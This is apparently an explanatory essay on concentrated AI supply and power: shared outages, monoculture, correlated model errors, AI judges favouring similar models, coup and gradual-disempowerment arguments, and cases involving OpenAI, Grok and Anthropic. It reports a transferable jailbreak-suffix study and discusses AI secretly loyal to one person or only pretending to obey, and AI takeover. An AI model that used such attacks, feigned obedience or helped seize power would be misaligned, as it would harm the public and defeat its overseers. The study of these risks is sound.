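A day after the outages, International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* reported that none of the companies had published a detailed explanation. OpenAI later marked its incident page "Write-up published", but neither Anthropic nor SpaceXAI publicly confirmed that Claude had been running on the machines that failed. A link between the Claude and Grok outages is unconfirmed but probably more likely than not. There is little reason to think that all three outages shared a cause.

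In an earlier outage, on 23 July, some ChatGPT users had errors for much of the day. OpenAI (2026) traced them to an infrastructure company whose maintenance system had removed network routes from more equipment than intended. Service had begun to recover when the same company's automatic protection against attacks started blocking legitimate traffic, and the errors returned. Users could not have identified these causes from ChatGPT's error messages alone.

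### Why firms choose the same algorithm

Organisations that use the same model can share its flaws as well as its outages. A flaw that produces plausible but wrong answers is harder to notice than an outage because everything appears to work.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms hiring from the same group of candidates. The firms hire in random order, and the second picks from whoever is left. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking, including the same mistakes, whereas the evaluators make their mistakes independently.

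A simplified version with invented numbers shows the result. Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the rest are equally good. The algorithm misses that candidate 10% of the time, and an evaluator does so 20% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 45% | 54% |
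| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44% | 48% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 45% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 48% if both had kept their evaluators. The candidate is also more likely to get no job offer. This happens 10% of the time when both firms use the algorithm, because the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake. With two independent evaluators it happens only 4% of the time, because both must make the mistake.

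In the earlier example of 100 hospitals that share one security product, monoculture made the shutdowns coincide without changing each hospital's risk. Here, monoculture makes the average outcome worse, even without a crash or attack. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone down because each driver has a reason to take it.

The result depends on how accurate the algorithm is. If it overlooked the outstanding candidate less than 4% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. In this example, the candidate is hired 98% of the time when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its own evaluator. This is the best arrangement, but neither firm wants to be the one using the evaluator.

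Some candidates may benefit from monoculture. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg found that in a market with many employers, monoculture led employers to hire worse candidates, but more of the people they hired got their first choice of job. When every employer uses the same algorithm, the candidates it rates highest can choose where to work, but those it underrates can't find an employer that rates them differently.

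### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms would avoid the problem if each bought a different algorithm and the algorithms' errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether language models' errors are independent. They compared more than 350 models, using two public collections of test results and a task in which models judged how well résumés matched job advertisements.

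In one of the collections, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same internal design, made more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and designs. A buyer who chooses the two best models may therefore get less diversity than one who pairs a good model with a weaker one.

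Shared errors make it less useful to have one model check another. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time. If they fail independently, both will be wrong on about 10 questions and give the same wrong answer to about 6, so comparing their answers will reveal about 94 of the first model's 100 mistakes. If the same questions tend to be hard for both, so that both are wrong on 50, they will give the same wrong answer to about 30 and the comparison will reveal only about 70 mistakes. Knight and Leveson found a similar pattern in separately written programs, which tended to fail on the same inputs.

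Developers also use language models as judges, to grade other models' answers when there are too many for people to read. Goel, Strüber and colleagues examined this practice in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reward accuracy, since any two excellent models will agree on most questions by both being right. In its simplest form, the measure is

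κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

where c is how often two models agree, and e is how often they would agree if they were equally accurate but made their mistakes independently. On questions with four possible answers, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about 0.46. A value of zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

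Goel and colleagues found that AI models acting as judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. The preference remained after they accounted for accuracy, so the tendency of better models to be similar to one another and to deserve higher marks does not fully explain it. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. If that trend continues, strong models may be poor at checking one another when people also find it hard to check them.

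The multiple-choice results may not carry over to every other use, but *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in open-ended writing. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

Models can share security flaws too. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used freely available models to find strings of characters that made the models answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models they had not used in the search. The attack worked on GPT-3.5 in about 88% of cases, on GPT-4 in about 54% and on Claude 2 in about 2%. Those models are now old, and developers have changed their defences since, but the experiment still shows that different companies' products can have the same weakness, and that some may escape it.

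### What official bodies say

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts, has a section warning that if banks, hospitals and other essential services all rely on a few models, one bug could disrupt them all at once. The 2026 edition has no equivalent section, and its chapter on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy. The experts had narrowed the report's scope to risks that emerge as AI becomes more capable, so the omission does not show that they now consider such dependence harmless.

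The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from major economies, distinguished two dangers in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Many institutions depend on a few providers, and they use similar models and data, which could lead them to buy or sell the same assets together. A second provider could help a bank survive the loss of the first, but it would do little to prevent simultaneous selling if both providers' models recommend it.

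The board's follow-up, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks. To judge a provider's importance, an authority needs to know which functions depend on it, how many institutions use it and how easily they could replace it. Banks can usually name the companies they pay but may not know which model those companies use or where it runs.

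*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, distinguishes concentrated supply from "model uniformity". It adds that speed worsens the risk, since automated traders can all react before a person has understood the first price change. Among other measures, it suggests strengthening circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall and work even if every model makes the same mistake.

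Regulators have so far supervised cloud providers more than AI model developers. In November 2025 the European financial supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, which puts them under direct oversight. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

### Using several providers

After the September outages, Forrester analyst Charlie Dai told ITPro that companies should use several models and have fallback procedures. A second provider can greatly reduce downtime, but shared causes of failure limit the benefit. A service that is down 1% of the time is unavailable for about 88 hours a year. Two such services that fail independently would both be down at once for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each one's downtime comes from shared causes (a beta factor of 10%), both would be down for about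 nine and a half hours, and adding a third provider would save less than an hour more.

A shared cause of failure can undo the benefit of using several suppliers. Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code, offers models from several companies. International Business Times reports that Cursor blamed problems at Grok and Claude for its own disruption on 3 September. If both of those failures came from Memphis, the two suppliers relied partly on the same equipment.

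There is also a difficulty that a single buyer cannot see. Suppose three providers each serve a third of all demand and run at 80% of their capacity. One of them fails, and all its customers switch to the other two, as they had planned. Each remaining provider now faces demand equal to 120% of its capacity, and both may fail as well. Without the backup plans, only a third of customers would have lost service. To absorb the loss safely, each provider would have to keep a third of its capacity idle in normal times. With n equal providers, the share each can safely use is

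(n − 1) / n

Keeping AI chips idle is expensive, and providers have had few to spare. Until its agreement with SpaceX, Anthropic gave some subscribers lower usage limits at peak hours. A surge in demand may have caused outages before. In June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all went down on the same morning, and Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that a message on Perplexity's site attributed the problem to too many requests. A customer who needs a backup should therefore pay to reserve capacity rather than assume that another provider will have room.

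The value of a second provider depends on which failure the customer wants to survive:

| Failure | Does a second model provider help? |
|---|---|
| One developer's routing error | Yes, if the software switches automatically |
| Loss of a data centre that both providers rent | Only if one of them has enough capacity elsewhere |
| A surge of users from a failed rival | Only with reserved capacity |
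| A wrong answer that both models give | No |
| A long halt at TSMC | Not for new capacity, though existing services continue |

A smaller model on the customer's own computers would keep working during a developer's routing error, the loss of a rented data centre or a surge of users. It would offer little protection against errors that both models make, since it probably learned from much the same text. Those errors need a check from something that doesn't learn that way. A bank can compare a model's payment instruction with a fixed limit, and a hospital can have a pharmacist confirm a dose. But people need practice at such work. If staff have let a model calculate doses for three years, the hospital should test whether they can still calculate them before counting on them as a backup.

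## The argument that concentrated power over AI is a failure

A pharmacist who checks the dose a model recommends guards against the model's mistakes. Workers also guard against abuses by their superiors, as when a clerk refuses to falsify a record or a soldier refuses to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did those jobs and followed every instruction correctly, no one would be there to refuse such orders, even though no system had malfunctioned.

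Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use such AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. Hadshar takes a wider view in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile she wrote for an organisation that gives careers advice. She asks how a few people might come to make all the important decisions about the future, with or without a coup. Together, these works make an argument with six premises:

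1. Rulers today need many people to cooperate with them.
2. AI could replace those people.
3. Very few people may control the most capable AI.
4. That AI would obey them, openly or covertly.
5. Existing checks on power would not adapt in time.
6. The result would be very bad and hard to reverse.

The argument concerns AI that would surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. This AI would not have to malfunction, unlike in the more familiar worry about AI takeover, where AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and seize control themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists "human takeover" as a separate challenge that could remain even if AI does what its developers intend.

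An AI that helps its owner seize a government has served its owner's purpose. Calling the result a failure means judging it by the government's purpose instead. In a democracy, that purpose includes letting citizens choose and remove their rulers, which a coup prevents even if the AI works well.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If each has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 53% chance. At 70% each it has a 12% chance, and at 50% each less than 2%. These figures are invented, but a critic doesn't need to refute every premise, because a good objection to one can greatly lower the conclusion's probability.

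### Why rulers need other people

Armies need soldiers, governments need officials and economies need workers, so even dictators depend on others. Davidson and colleagues argue that this naturally spreads power through society. The smallest group that can direct a country is usually large, and workers who strike or soldiers who mutiny can form the equivalent of a blocking coalition in a voting body.

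However, some coups have needed very few people. 80,000 Hours mentions one in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 that used 60 soldiers, and another in Ghana in 1981 that used ten. Rulers may therefore not need much cooperation, even without AI.

But those ten soldiers also needed the rest of the army not to intervene. Plotters often succeed by convincing everyone else that resistance is hopeless or that the coup is already over. Standing aside is a form of cooperation, and plotters struggle to get it where soldiers expect one another to defend the constitution. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, so the first premise describes those countries well, and AI would change more there than in a state that a few officers could already seize.

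### Could AI replace them?

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much labour one company could command by 2030. They expect the largest AI company to have chips that perform about 10²³ operations a second, while estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between one million (10²³/10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³/10¹³) copies. Each could work every hour of the year, nearly five times as many hours as an American worker.

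At the lower end, this would equal about five million workers, a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who do research and development worldwide. The upper end would be 50 billion. An estimate this wide supports the claim that one company could have a very large workforce, but not any particular claim about what that workforce could do.

According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of research and development work that the company's AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year to August 2026. The paper also notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

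The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that abilities like these take a long time to change society. Companies have to build useful products, organisations have to rearrange their work, and regulators proceed cautiously where mistakes can kill. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings. If AI spreads as slowly, institutions will have time to adjust. Chan and colleagues accept that scientific experiments, supply chains for unusual materials and compliance with regulations could slow things down.

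One reply is that someone who wants to seize power doesn't have to automate a whole economy. It may be enough to replace the people who could stop them. AI companies can automate their own research without much outside permission, and armies may rush to automate if they fear falling behind a rival. 80,000 Hours reports that forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030.

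This reply seems stronger for AI research, which is mostly digital, than for armies. One autonomous weapon system is far from an army without soldiers, and robots need much more development before they can do everything a soldier does. However, Davidson and colleagues also describe routes that do not depend on a government deploying robots. A group with much better AI than anyone else might hack an army's existing weapons, or get better advice on exploiting weaknesses in a constitution.

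### Who would control the AI?

Control of AI could narrow in two ways. Fewer organisations might be able to build the best systems, because costs are rising and a government might merge the leading projects. Within each organisation, fewer people might have access. Many researchers now need the newest models for their work, but if AI did that work, a company might no longer need the researchers. It might also restrict its most dangerous systems for safety reasons while its chief executive demanded full access.

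The spread of AI so far suggests that power over it may not become concentrated. Davidson and colleagues count over twenty groups that have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present model in about two years. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis from May 2026 that put the best open models, which anyone can download, only four months behind the best closed ones.

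Whether a four-month lag is short depends on how fast the leader is moving. If rivals are L months behind and the leader advances at s times the present pace, the gap between them is worth

s × L

months of progress at the present pace. Davidson and colleagues cite a forecast by Davidson of what would happen once AI can do all AI research. He gives a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months. In that case s is 9, and a four-month lag would be worth 36 months, about the time between the releases of GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

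Chan and colleagues examine whether such an acceleration is likely. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but new ideas also become harder to find. Economists describe the balance between these effects with a number, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. One study of three areas of AI research put its central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

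A shortage of computing power may well also prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the evidence is mixed on whether those tests must get larger as models do. If they must, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. The third premise is therefore weak if AI keeps improving at roughly its present pace, and much stronger if automated research lets the leader pull away. Comparisons of released models may also understate the gap between the leader and its rivals, because companies use new models internally for months before releasing them.

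Competition is another reason for doubt, because if several developers have similar systems, each can expose or resist another's attempt to seize power. Davidson and colleagues agree that the risk is much higher with only one leading project, because nobody outside it would have AI good enough to inspect its systems. Government departments and armed forces would also depend on "a single point of failure", so an outage could stop their work, and whoever controlled the AI might turn it against them.

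Even when there are several AI developers, one of them can still betray its own customers. An army that buys all its systems from one company gains little protection from that company's rivals unless those rivals can inspect the systems.

### Whom would it obey?

AI systems should usually follow the instructions of people with legitimate authority, but those instructions can conflict with the law. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country under threat of war that buys robots to replace its soldiers. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. Some of the robots may then carry out an illegal order that a human soldier would have refused.

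Even careful designers would find it hard to write the right rule for when an AI system should refuse an order. In a constitutional crisis, courts and officials may disagree about what is legal, and the system may not know enough about recent events to judge. Refusing too readily makes it useless for ordinary work, but a system that is too obedient removes a check that human conscience used to provide.

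An AI system might also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve an institution. Researchers have already trained AI systems to have hidden objectives, but these have been simple and easy to find. Davidson and colleagues worry that inspectors may later have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or too little access to its systems. They accept that detection methods will also improve, so this part of the premise is uncertain.

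Many researchers think advanced AI is more likely to obey nobody reliably than to obey a small group, and they consider that the more urgent problem. 80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover first among the world's problems. If an AI is plainly disobedient, few people will trust it to carry out a coup. But if it only pretends to obey, somebody might use it to seize power and then lose that power to the AI. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a coup is possible whether or not developers can make AI obey reliably.

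After a coup, only an obedient AI would keep the leader in power. AI takeover and human takeover are therefore partly alternatives. Making AI more obedient reduces the risk of AI takeover, but it increases the risk of human takeover unless developers also decide which orders the AI should refuse. How urgent each danger is depends largely on how hard it is to make AI obedient.

### Would existing checks hold?

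Nearly everyone who has power today would lose it if a small group took over. Voters, courts, legislatures, journalists and rival companies have strong reasons to resist, and 80,000 Hours concedes that they might succeed. The case for the fifth premise is that AI could weaken them before they realised how much they could lose.

One problem is speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of the past century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which lasted 13 days, would have been over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been different and riskier. At ten times the speed, 40 years of technological change would take place in the four years between presidential elections.

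Governments now have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and educated, because productive workers pay more tax. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI companies paid most of the taxes instead, officials might look after those companies first. Elections could continue but have less effect.

A company could outgrow the state without breaking a law. Suppose a company produces 1% of world output, and the ratio of its output to everyone else's rises by 30% a year. It would produce half of world output in about 17 or 18 years, and 99% in about 35. For comparison, 80,000 Hours calculates that the revenue of Walmart, the largest company by revenue, is about 0.6% of world output. This looks like one of the less likely routes, because the company would have to keep its technology from spreading all that time while governments declined to tax it, regulate it or break it up.

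People also have to know what is happening before they can resist. Hadshar imagines a company called Apex that supplies the AI advisers to the government council that oversees it. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a competitor, the council's economic models forecast collapse, and he drops the idea. Apex gradually gets its way on every important decision without anyone seizing power.

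Institutions have begun to adapt, but slowly. Davidson and colleagues noted in April 2025 that nothing required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. Some mandatory reporting rules existed by September 2026, but Chan and colleagues found that these either did not properly cover the use of AI in a company's own research or did not specify what to report. These gaps support the premise only if AI progress speeds up a great deal, because at the present pace legislators would have time to revise the rules.

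### How bad, and for how long?

A small group with unchecked power could do terrible things. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979. 80,000 Hours adds that people willing to seize power may have other bad traits, and that even well-meaning rulers could change their minds without facing consequences. Even if a ruler stayed kind, everyone else would depend on that kindness, which Pettit would call domination.

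Concentrated power over AI could also have good outcomes. AI might create so much wealth that people without political power lived better than today's rich. A ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to silence critics. With only one developer, nobody would neglect safety to stay ahead, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours takes these benefits seriously and is unsure whether concentrated power would make the other dangers of AI better or worse overall. A struggle for that power might encourage reckless behaviour before anyone won it, and regulation or international agreements might bring some of the same benefits with less harm.

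The sixth premise is strongest on how long such a regime could last. Caplan's totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies, but AI could also protect a regime from threats at home. If AI systems did all the work and all the fighting, strikes and uprisings would have little effect. If the systems kept pursuing a ruler's goals, the regime might continue unchanged after the ruler's death.

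Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2023 that sufficiently advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely, which writers on the subject call lock-in. Davidson and colleagues accept that other countries could prevent lock-in by a regime that controlled only one state, unless those countries had bound themselves by treaties that were also locked in.

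Even imperfect lock-in can matter. A regime with a constant 5% chance of falling each year lasts 20 years on average. If AI cut that chance to 0.1%, the average would rise to 1,000 years. Nobody knows whether AI could do this, since no government has yet run without human officials. The AI systems would also have to keep the same goals through repeated repairs and replacements, which would be hard in a regime that nobody inside can correct.

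### Could a warning make things worse?

Someone could accept all six premises and still doubt that campaigners should publicise them. Warnings might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power. If officials and executives came to believe that their rivals were preparing to do so, some might try to act first. A law that gave a government more control over AI companies could make it harder for an executive to stage a coup but easier for a president.

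80,000 Hours treats concentrated power over AI as a serious problem, and advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. It favours measures that would be hard for a power-seeker to misuse, such as greater transparency and inspections for hidden objectives, over detailed descriptions of how someone might take over. That is sensible advice for choosing among safeguards, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. People who want power may think of using AI to get it without anyone's help, and secrecy would keep the warning from people who could resist them.

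### What experts estimated

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

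The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first assuming that governments and companies would add no further safeguards against AI, and then assuming that governments and companies would make practical and cost-effective efforts. The table compares power centralisation with the three risks that scored slightly higher for severity.

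| Risk | Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards (95% interval) | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |

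The differences in severity are tiny and the intervals overlap, so the order means little. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%. The experts expected practical safeguards to reduce the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by about two fifths, and from competition by more than half.

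The 18% figure covers more than AI-enabled coups, because Saeri and colleagues defined power centralisation broadly enough to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, the global collapse of democracy, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The financial threshold is about 0.1% of annual world output, so an expert could have predicted a "catastrophe" far milder than a lasting dictatorship.

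The choice of experts may also have raised the estimates. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about its risks, and only a fifth of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track took part. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. The panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards, which suggests generous estimates, a low threshold for catastrophe, or both. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take concentrated power as seriously as cyberattacks, but much weaker evidence of how likely a takeover is.

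Chan and colleagues identify three main risks from automated AI research: loss of control, change too rapid for society to manage, and the erosion of checks on power. They argue that existing checks work only while no one can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". Their co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so the concern is not confined to the industry's critics. But Tom Davidson is also a co-author, and Hadshar wrote or co-wrote both of the main statements of the argument. Like programs written by one team, these works may share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent authors would be.

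### Concentration without catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines possible failures step by step and holds that concentrated power over AI is not by itself a catastrophe. An argument that it leads to one must also explain how the powerful come to do harm and why nobody can correct them. The paper adds that spreading AI widely is not automatically safe either, because someone still has to monitor and govern how people use it.

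The last two premises of the argument above provide those explanations, and they rest more on forecasts than the other premises do. A company may control most of the world's best AI and still obey courts, pay taxes and lose customers. Its power would then be a reason to watch it closely, but not yet a catastrophe.

Sienicki and Sienicki agree that harm can occur while AI works exactly as its operators intend. But they call a loss of power permanent only if people have lost every realistic way of regaining their influence. Failing to remove a regime in ten or even fifty years would not meet that standard. A coup could therefore be a severe political failure, with thousands of victims, and still not be a permanent one.

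### When nobody seizes power

People could also lose their influence without any group taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voters and consumers influence these systems deliberately, while workers influence them without trying, because a state that lets its workforce starve soon has no production to tax. If AI did the work, both kinds of influence could shrink.

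In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for nearly 70% of spending. Firms have good reasons to replace workers with cheaper AI. A firm that had people check every decision might lose business to one that did not. As wages fell, so would workers' share of spending, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. The richest firms could then lobby against laws meant to protect human jobs, and no one in this process would need to want power over others.

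Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might grow richer while AI systems make more and more of the important decisions, which would make their loss of control easy to overlook. Or people might be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably.

| | A few people seize power | AI systems seize power | Gradual disempowerment |
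|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone plan it? | Yes, the people who benefit | The AI systems do | No |
| Do AI systems act as their operators intend? | Yes | No | They may |
| Who makes the main decisions afterwards? | A small group | AI systems | Mostly AI systems, or organisations that no longer need people |

In voting theory terms, a coup makes the winning coalition very small, while gradual disempowerment takes away people's blocking coalitions. Eventually, no group of people, however large, may be able to stop the economy or the state by withdrawing their work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from the combined actions of many agents.

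Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not remain in charge of AI systems just because a few of them own the systems. Owners may be unable to follow work done so quickly and on such a scale, and those who try may lose to competitors who don't. Hadshar points out that the same pressures could stop halfway, with most people powerless and a few owners in control. The two accounts would then describe the same outcome but differ on whether anyone had chosen it.

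*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Much of their argument depends on that assumption. In earlier waves of automation, machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, and this could happen again if AI remained poor at some valuable kinds of work. Labour's share of income would be one of the first things to check for a change. A fall would not prove that people had lost their influence, because they could keep some of it as shareholders or through taxes on the owners of AI, provided they secured those rights while governments still needed their work.

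## Cases in which one party decided alone in AI development

In the best-known fight over control of an AI company, at OpenAI in November 2023, workers decided the outcome because they could withhold their labour. In later disputes, a single employee, a government department or a supplier made the decision, and the people affected had less power to resist.

### OpenAI's board

In 2023 a non-profit with six directors controlled OpenAI, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. Investors had no vote, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. The directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity.

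On Friday 17 November, four directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no examples. The other two directors were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair and resigned from the company that day.

By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which included only one of those four.

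Any four directors could formally make a decision, and the staff had no vote. The staff could still block the directors by threatening to leave, which would have left the company with almost no employees. Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat believable. The employees also had money at stake, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Their near-unanimity is therefore weak evidence about whether Altman had been candid.

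Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman, said in a 2024 interview that he had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. WilmerHale, a law firm hired to investigate, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety or finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of these findings, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

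The staff stopped a small group from acting alone, but that group was also the main formal check on Altman, which shows that a blocking coalition can protect a powerful person as well as restrain one.

Such a coalition would be weaker if AI did most of the work. In 2023 about 91% of the employees threatened to leave. If AI had done 90% of the company's work and stayed under the board's control, the same walkout would have stopped only about 9% of the work. The employees might still have been hard to replace if they did tasks that AI could not, but the board would have had much more time to look for substitutes.

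### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), began answering questions about baseball and television with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. A chatbot receives standing instructions from its operator, called a system prompt, along with each user's question. xAI announced the next day that someone had changed the system prompt for Grok's replies on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change required Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. According to xAI, whoever made the change had bypassed the normal review and broken company policy.

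xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, which led to speculation that he was involved, but no public evidence shows that he ordered the change. The company's explanation is also its own account, which no outside investigator has confirmed.

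If that account is right, one person could change what Grok told everyone who used it on X. An enforced review would require at least two people to make such a change, and publishing the instructions would let outsiders spot a suspicious one. QuadrigaCX had no comparable internal review or outside scrutiny.

A review of changes only works if the reviewers recognise a bad change and are free to reject it. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI attributed this to a software update that had restored old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The update was live for 16 hours, and xAI did not describe it as unauthorised. A review would also do little to restrain an owner who can dismiss the reviewers.

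### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic openly claimed a right to limit what its model did, including for the military. According to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic considered Claude not yet safe to use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and insisted that the government agree not to use it for either.

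The department feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work that the department considered necessary and allowed by its contract. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, took three steps, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes:

- They designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security.
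- They ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently.
- They banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts. Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that the department had made separate designations under two laws, so the company could win one case and lose the other.

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
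|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | Blocked the government's measures on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | Found the designation unlawful in late August | Upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her observation that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage. She also called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

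The judges in Washington had to decide whether the other law allowed the designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for it, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions and did not dispute Lin's conclusions, but held that the law depended on what Anthropic did rather than why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

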